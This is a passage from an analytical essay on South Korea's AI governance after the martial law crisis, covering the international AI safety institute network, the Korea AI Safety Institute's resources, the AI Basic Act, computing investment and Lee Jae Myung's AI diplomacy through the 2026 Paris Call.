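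They made no decision, and slides from the Korea AI Safety Institute record that the chair remained unsettled from the Paris summit until July. The slides list this alongside the change of government in Washington and the British institute's new name, which replaced "safety" with "security" just after the summit. Kim was nevertheless optimistic, saying in Choonsik Yoo's *AI safety institute network not endangered, despite uncertainty, South Korean official says* (2025) that the network had held all its planned events in Paris and would meet next in Vancouver.

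In July the members agreed that Britain would take over from the United States after November. Kim made this public in Choonsik Yoo's *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (2025). The members also discussed a new name, but some objected and they kept the old one for the time being.

No published account explains why Korea lost out, or even confirms that Yoo made his proposal in Paris. The Asia Business Daily's report on his meetings there does not mention it. The crisis may have hurt Korea's chances, because a president could have asked other leaders for support in February, and members may have hesitated to pick a country whose government might soon change. But Britain's much greater experience and larger staff are a better explanation, and Korea had had an elected president for several weeks by the time the members chose Britain in July.

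### The network under its new name

The members met again in San Diego in December 2025, alongside a large AI research conference. This time they changed the name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that it had become Network Coordinator. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) quoted a draft document that described the change as a "re-focus" of priorities. All ten members stayed in the network.

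The network now works mainly on how to test AI models well. The British AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the points of agreement from San Diego: evaluators should decide what they want to find out before testing, describe their methods so that others can repeat the test, and state how uncertain the results are. They should also test in different languages and cultures, because safeguards may not work equally well in all of them. The joint tests for Paris had examined this concern.

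Members and companies did not settle whether every evaluation needs a risk model, which explains how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. They were also unsure how to test complete AI systems rather than the models inside them, and how much to publish about tests of dangerous abilities. Governments would have to answer these questions before they could agree on thresholds.

The United States remains in the network through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The administration has accepted technical work on measurement, although it rejected the Paris declaration.

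Korea had not won the network's leadership, but it did host the network. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reported that the network met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside another AI research conference, and completed its first guidance document on good practice.

### The Korea AI Safety Institute in 2026

The institute has much less money than its main partners. Lee Jeong-heon, a lawmaker from the governing Democratic Party, obtained figures from the science ministry and the institute, and Kim Dong-won (2026) published them in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, an article for ZDNet Korea. The staff numbers are only roughly comparable because they cover different kinds of employees.

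| Country | Budget in won | Staff | Planned growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | 8.9 billion | 6 technical evaluators | None given |
| United States | 23.2 billion | 34 | 80 |
| Japan | More than 80 billion | 31 | 60 in 2026, later 200 |
| United Kingdom | 121.6 billion | About 200, over 100 of them technical | None given |

Korea's six evaluators test whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether users can get around the safeguards. They have five GPU servers, two of them rented, which Lee's office considers too few to test the largest models properly. Lee wants parliament to give the institute its own budget and control over hiring, because it still belongs to ETRI. The government placed it there before martial law and has kept it there under an elected president, so the crisis cannot be the main reason for the institute's weakness.

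Despite this, the institute has found work at home and abroad. It has assessed the models in a government programme to develop Korean foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. It also helped check AI systems before Kakao and the National Assembly put them into use, and studied the safety of AI agents with a research institute in Singapore. According to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (Akinai, 2026), thirty people attended its first joint technical workshop with its Japanese counterpart on 8 and 9 October 2026.

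The institute is also becoming more open about its evaluation results. Kim said in January 2025 that they would stay confidential, but in June 2026 the institute decided to publish them gradually, as Lee Na-yeon (2026) reported in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*.

The AI Safety Institute's biggest remaining problem is getting access to new models before their release. In Kim Dong-won's *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (2026), an interview for the institute's second anniversary, its director said that companies do not open their models just because the institute wants to test them. He wants Korea to secure access through diplomacy and legislation while the institute improves its skills. Kim Dong-won's *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다* (2026) describes Korea's ambition to evaluate AI as a third country if the United States and China cannot check each other's systems directly.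 That role also calls for early access, because neither government is likely to rely on an institute that sees a model only after its release.

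## AI policy under the acting presidents and under Lee Jae Myung

Eight days after Yoon declared martial law, Choonsik Yoo (2024), a reporter for the news service MLex, predicted that the crisis would damage Korea's whole AI programme. In *South Korea's AI ambitions become early victim of political deadlock*, he wrote that the country's hopes of leading in AI had "hit a serious snag" and that it risked falling behind its rivals while the parties focused on a likely presidential election. He argued that a later settlement would help little because "time is the most critical factor in the AI race".

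The forecast about legislation proved wrong in just over two weeks. Its accuracy on computing is harder to judge, because the government expanded its plans during the crisis but its biggest project then fell behind schedule.

### The AI Basic Act

Lawmakers first introduced a general AI bill in July 2020. Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer at the consultancy VeraSafe, said in *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation on the map* that the bill began with a "permit first, regulate later" approach and stalled in the Assembly before the 2024 election over worries about generative AI and deepfakes. Members of the Assembly elected in 2024 introduced 19 separate bills and argued mostly about which government body should enforce the law and how far regulation should go.

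The dates of the committee votes in the table come from the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Date | Step | Who held presidential power |
|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2024 | The science committee approves a single bill merged from the 19 | Yoon |
| 17 December 2024 | The judiciary committee approves it | Han Duck-soo, acting |
| 26 December 2024 | The full Assembly passes it by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions | Han Duck-soo, acting |
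| 10 January 2025 | The bill goes to the acting president | Choi Sang-mok, acting |
| 21 January 2025 | The government promulgates the law | Choi Sang-mok, acting |
| 22 January 2026 | The law takes effect | Lee Jae Myung |

The hardest bargaining ended a week before martial law, when the science committee merged the bills. Members of both main parties on the judiciary committee wanted to pass the merged bill quickly but disagreed on details, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*. The bill exempts AI for defence and national security and lets a presidential decree define what that covers. Kim Yong-min of the Democratic Party feared that the exemption would be too broad. He said that someone had tracked lawmakers' locations during the "recent insurrection", meaning martial law, and asked whether AI could be used to do the same. Park Jun-tae of Yoon's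 People Power Party objected to the science ministry's new powers to investigate companies.

Science Minister Yoo Sang-im replied to Kim that the bill was only a basic law, and that parliament could regulate military AI separately. A culture ministry official then asked that the bill require disclosure of the data used to train generative AI. Yoo answered that Han, three days into his acting presidency, had settled that matter between the ministries that morning.

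The Assembly passed the AI bill the day before it impeached Han in the dispute over the Constitutional Court's empty seats. Only one of the 264 members present voted against the bill, even though the parties could not agree on who should judge Yoon. A veto was unlikely because the bill had support from all parties, unlike the six opposition bills Han had vetoed a week earlier, and Min saw no reason for the acting president to block it. Inaction would not have stopped it either, because under the Constitution a bill becomes law after 15 days unless the president returns it to the Assembly.

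Agreement was easier because lawmakers had left many of the difficult details for later. In *South Korea's Evolving AI Regulations* (2025), published by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, Seungmin (Helen) Lee expected the law to have limited impact. The law did not directly address political or sexual deepfakes, critics found its definition of "high-impact" AI unclear, and fines could not exceed 30 million won, about $22,000. Some critics wanted to delay the law until January 2029, but the government kept to the original date. In December 2025 the Assembly passed a first amendment, which MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025) described as mainly giving a legal basis to newer initiatives.

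Even so, the law helped Korean diplomacy. Korea could present itself as the second jurisdiction, after the European Union, with a comprehensive AI law, and Yoo Sang-im did so in Paris seven weeks after the vote. The law also gave a statutory basis to two bodies created under Yoon, the National AI Committee and the Korea AI Safety Institute, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed*. Yoon had promised the safety institute in Seoul, and the Assembly passed the law twelve days after impeaching him.

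The law includes some of the measures governments had discussed in Seoul. Providers of large-scale AI must have a risk management system, and large foreign providers without a Korean office must appoint a local representative, who is responsible for safety reports. These duties are binding, unlike the pledges companies made in Seoul. But most of the law concerns ordinary uses of AI, such as hiring and health care, and support for Korean industry.

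### Computing power and a national AI model

Choi did not go to the Paris summit, but within a week of it, on 17 February 2025, he told a government meeting that the race for AI supremacy was becoming a contest among nations as well as companies. He promised that Korea would secure 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, by the end of the year. Korea had only about 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2023, according to Lim (2025), in *South Korea wants to stockpile 10,000 GPUs*.

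Three days later Choi chaired the third meeting of the National AI Committee, which Yoon had led. About ten officials and 30 private experts attended, among them Naver's chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon. The government presented a plan to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. The Asia Business Daily's *Selecting a 'National Representative AI Team' to Develop World-Class AI Models* set out the main measures:

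- The government would choose a "national team" of companies to build a large language model and would support them with chips, data and money for salaries.
- A new supercomputer with 8,000 GPUs would bring the total to 18,000 by mid-2026.
- Companies could deduct 30–50% of their AI research spending and 15–35% of their investment from tax.
- By 2030, half of the AI chips in the planned National AI Computing Center would be Korean.

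None of the measures the newspaper reported from the plan concerns AI safety. In nine months, Korea's best-known AI initiative had gone from a summit on severe risks to a programme to catch up with the United States and China.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. The South Korean government had already intended to publish a computing plan by the end of March, and it broadened that plan in response to DeepSeek, as The Asia Business Daily's *Choi Acting President* reported. Choi referred to the "DeepSeek shock" in his speech to the committee, and he also pointed to enormous investment announcements in the United States and Europe. He had a domestic reason to act too, since a programme for industry was unlikely to provoke an opposition that could impeach him, but no source shows that this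 influenced the plan.

Seungmin Lee traces Korea's goal of AI competitiveness to a 2019 strategy under President Moon Jae-in and to Yoon's own 2022 plan, which promised $786 million over five years for AI chips. Yoon had also named innovation alongside safety at the Seoul summit. The balance between the two changed in early 2025. The crisis may have contributed by removing Yoon, who had hosted the summit, but a Korean government with a sitting president would have faced the same pressure from DeepSeek. France and Britain, which had no constitutional crisis, also gave more attention to investment or security in the same weeks.

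The computing centre is the best evidence for Choonsik Yoo's forecast. The government wanted private companies to build and run it jointly with the state and to open it in 2027. It held two tenders, which closed on 30 May and 13 June 2025, but received no bids. The first closed four days before the presidential election, so some companies may have been waiting for the next government, but the second closed after Lee Jae Myung had taken office. Companies disliked the terms, which gave the public side 51% of the venture and could oblige them to buy back its stake. Lee's government relaxed these conditions, and a consortium led by Samsung SDS applied that October. The unattractive contract therefore caused more of the delay than the lack of a president did, although a stronger government might have corrected it sooner.

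Lee's government also kept the national model project, which had begun under an acting president from the opposing camp who held office for less than three months. The government chose five teams for the project in August 2025.

### Leader-level diplomacy under Lee

Lee Jae Myung restored the access that Korea had lacked during the winter. On 17 June 2025, thirteen days after taking office, he spoke at the G7 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, at the host's invitation. He presented plans for an Asia-Pacific AI hub and for linking AI with energy policy, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Attends G7 Expanded Session*. He also met the leaders of ten countries and international organisations, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Lee Jae Myung attended the G7 Summit* (2025).

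On 24 September 2025, Lee chaired a UN Security Council debate on AI and international peace and security. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Gyeongju, which ended on 1 November, he and the other leaders adopted the APEC AI Initiative, a programme for innovation, training and AI infrastructure. APEC includes the United States and China. Both had signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, but they had not jointly backed any text from the Seoul or Paris summits. The initiative was easier to agree on because it dealt mainly with economic cooperation.

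Lee inherited both platforms. Korea had won its Security Council seat in 2023, under Yoon, and its turn to host APEC in 2025 had been settled long before martial law. The crisis came when Korea had no major AI meeting to host. If a president had been suspended in September or October 2025, the harm to Korea would have been much greater.

At the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, Lee proposed a "Global AI Basic Society", in which all countries would share the benefits of AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Attends G7, Calls for All Nations to Share AI Benefits* (2026). As an example of useful aid, he described a school in Ethiopia, run with LG and Korea's development agency, where young people learn electrical and computing skills. The next day he joined the leaders' lunch with company heads, titled "Ensuring a safe, fast and efficient deployment of artificial intelligence"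 in the G7 Information Centre's *List of business leaders participating in the working lunch* (2026). He argued there for inclusive growth and cybersecurity, according to New Kerala's *Importance of intl cooperation to strengthen resilience of energy supply chains* (2026).

The following month Lee held an AI summit of his own in San Francisco. About 150 people were due to attend, including investors, researchers and the heads of Samsung, SK, Hyundai Motor and Naver. Lee planned to hold separate meetings before the event with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Hock Tan of the chip designer Broadcom. Lee's office wanted these meetings to bring investment and partnerships, according to Moon Jang-won (2026), in *李, 美서 샘 올트먼·젠슨 황 만난다*. The office did not list early access to new models among its goals, though the director of the Korea AI Safety Institute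 hopes diplomacy will secure it.

On 24 July 2026 Lee read out a "San Francisco AI Declaration". Unlike the Seoul Declaration, it set out Korea's own plans and had no other governments as parties. According to Song Dae-seong (2026), *'샌프란 AI 선언' 이 대통령 "韓, 대체 불가 AI 공급망 핵심국가로 도약"*, it promised that Korea would become an irreplaceable part of the global AI supply chain, above all through its memory chips. Korea would also offer its factories, cities and logistics as a place to test AI, and help narrow the gap between leading and developing countries. The next day Lee told Korean residents that the country would turn from a follower into a global leader, The Korea Times reported in *Lee says emergence of AI era offers Korea new opportunity* (2026).

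### What Lee kept from Yoon's agenda

In his speeches, Lee emphasizes two of Yoon's three aims, innovation and inclusivity. He has expanded inclusivity from a general principle into the "AI Basic Society", in which no citizen should be left behind. Lee may not have taken the idea from Yoon, since he had campaigned for a "basic society" and a basic income for years before he became president.

Korea's policy on AI safety has changed most. Lee speaks of responsible, human-centred AI and of cybersecurity, but in the reports of his speeches in Evian and San Francisco, he does not share the Seoul ministers' concern about models that help make weapons or escape human control. This is partly because he went to San Francisco to attract investors. Korea's work on severe risks continues, but at the level of the Safety Institute and its small team of evaluators.

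Song's account of the San Francisco speech does not mention the Seoul summit either. Lee cited the AI Basic Act as proof of Korea's responsible approach. He also presented the martial law crisis as a point in Korea's favor, saying that economic life depends on fair and predictable rules and that the turmoil of "about two years ago" had proved the strength of Korean democracy. Under Han's acting presidency, by contrast, the foreign ministry had presented its UN resolution on military AI as building on the Seoul summit. Lee has an obvious reason not to praise a meeting that Yoon opened, but one speech to business leaders is not enough to show that Lee's government avoids the subject, and officials may cite the summit elsewhere.

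All of this is also an indirect effect of the crisis. Yoon's term would have run until May 2027, so without martial law he would probably have chaired the Security Council debate and hosted APEC. His speeches might have emphasized safety more, but he would have faced the same American government and competition from China.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

Severe AI risks returned to the diplomatic agenda in the autumn of 2026, but Korea did not take a leading role. On 21 September, leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint appeal, which Lee did not sign (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They called for mandatory testing before companies release their most advanced models and asked UN members to explore a new international institution. It could bring states together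 "when capability thresholds are crossed", an idea close to the risk thresholds that ministers had hoped to develop after the Seoul summit.

France then gathered governments and companies in Paris on 9 November, and the Élysée published the resulting declaration as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, covering misuse in cyberattacks and weapons as well as loss of human control. They agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings and share information about serious incidents. Developers committed to build shutdown mechanisms into their models, including for use during training. The declaration cites as its groundwork the company commitments made at the Seoul summit and the G7 meeting in Evian, which Lee attended.

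Korea had not signed the declaration by 10 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments on the day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, the list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also included Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Neither list contains a Korean company, although Naver and Samsung had joined the Seoul commitments.

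Eight of the eleven parties to the Seoul Declaration have backed the September appeal, the Paris Call or both, if von der Leyen's signature counts for the EU. Italy, the United States and Korea are on neither published list. Both texts remained open to new signatures, and some signatories joined the Paris Call late, so absence on the first day was not necessarily a refusal.

Korea has given no known official explanation for its absence. Poor relations with France are an unlikely reason, because Lee and Macron had agreed on 16 cooperation documents two months earlier, in fields including AI (Kim Mi-kyung, 2026, *한-프랑스, 협력문건 16건 채택*). Korea may have wanted to avoid displeasing Washington, though Japan and Britain, which are also close American allies, both signed. The impeachment cannot be the direct cause, because by then an elected president with full powers had been in office for 17 months.
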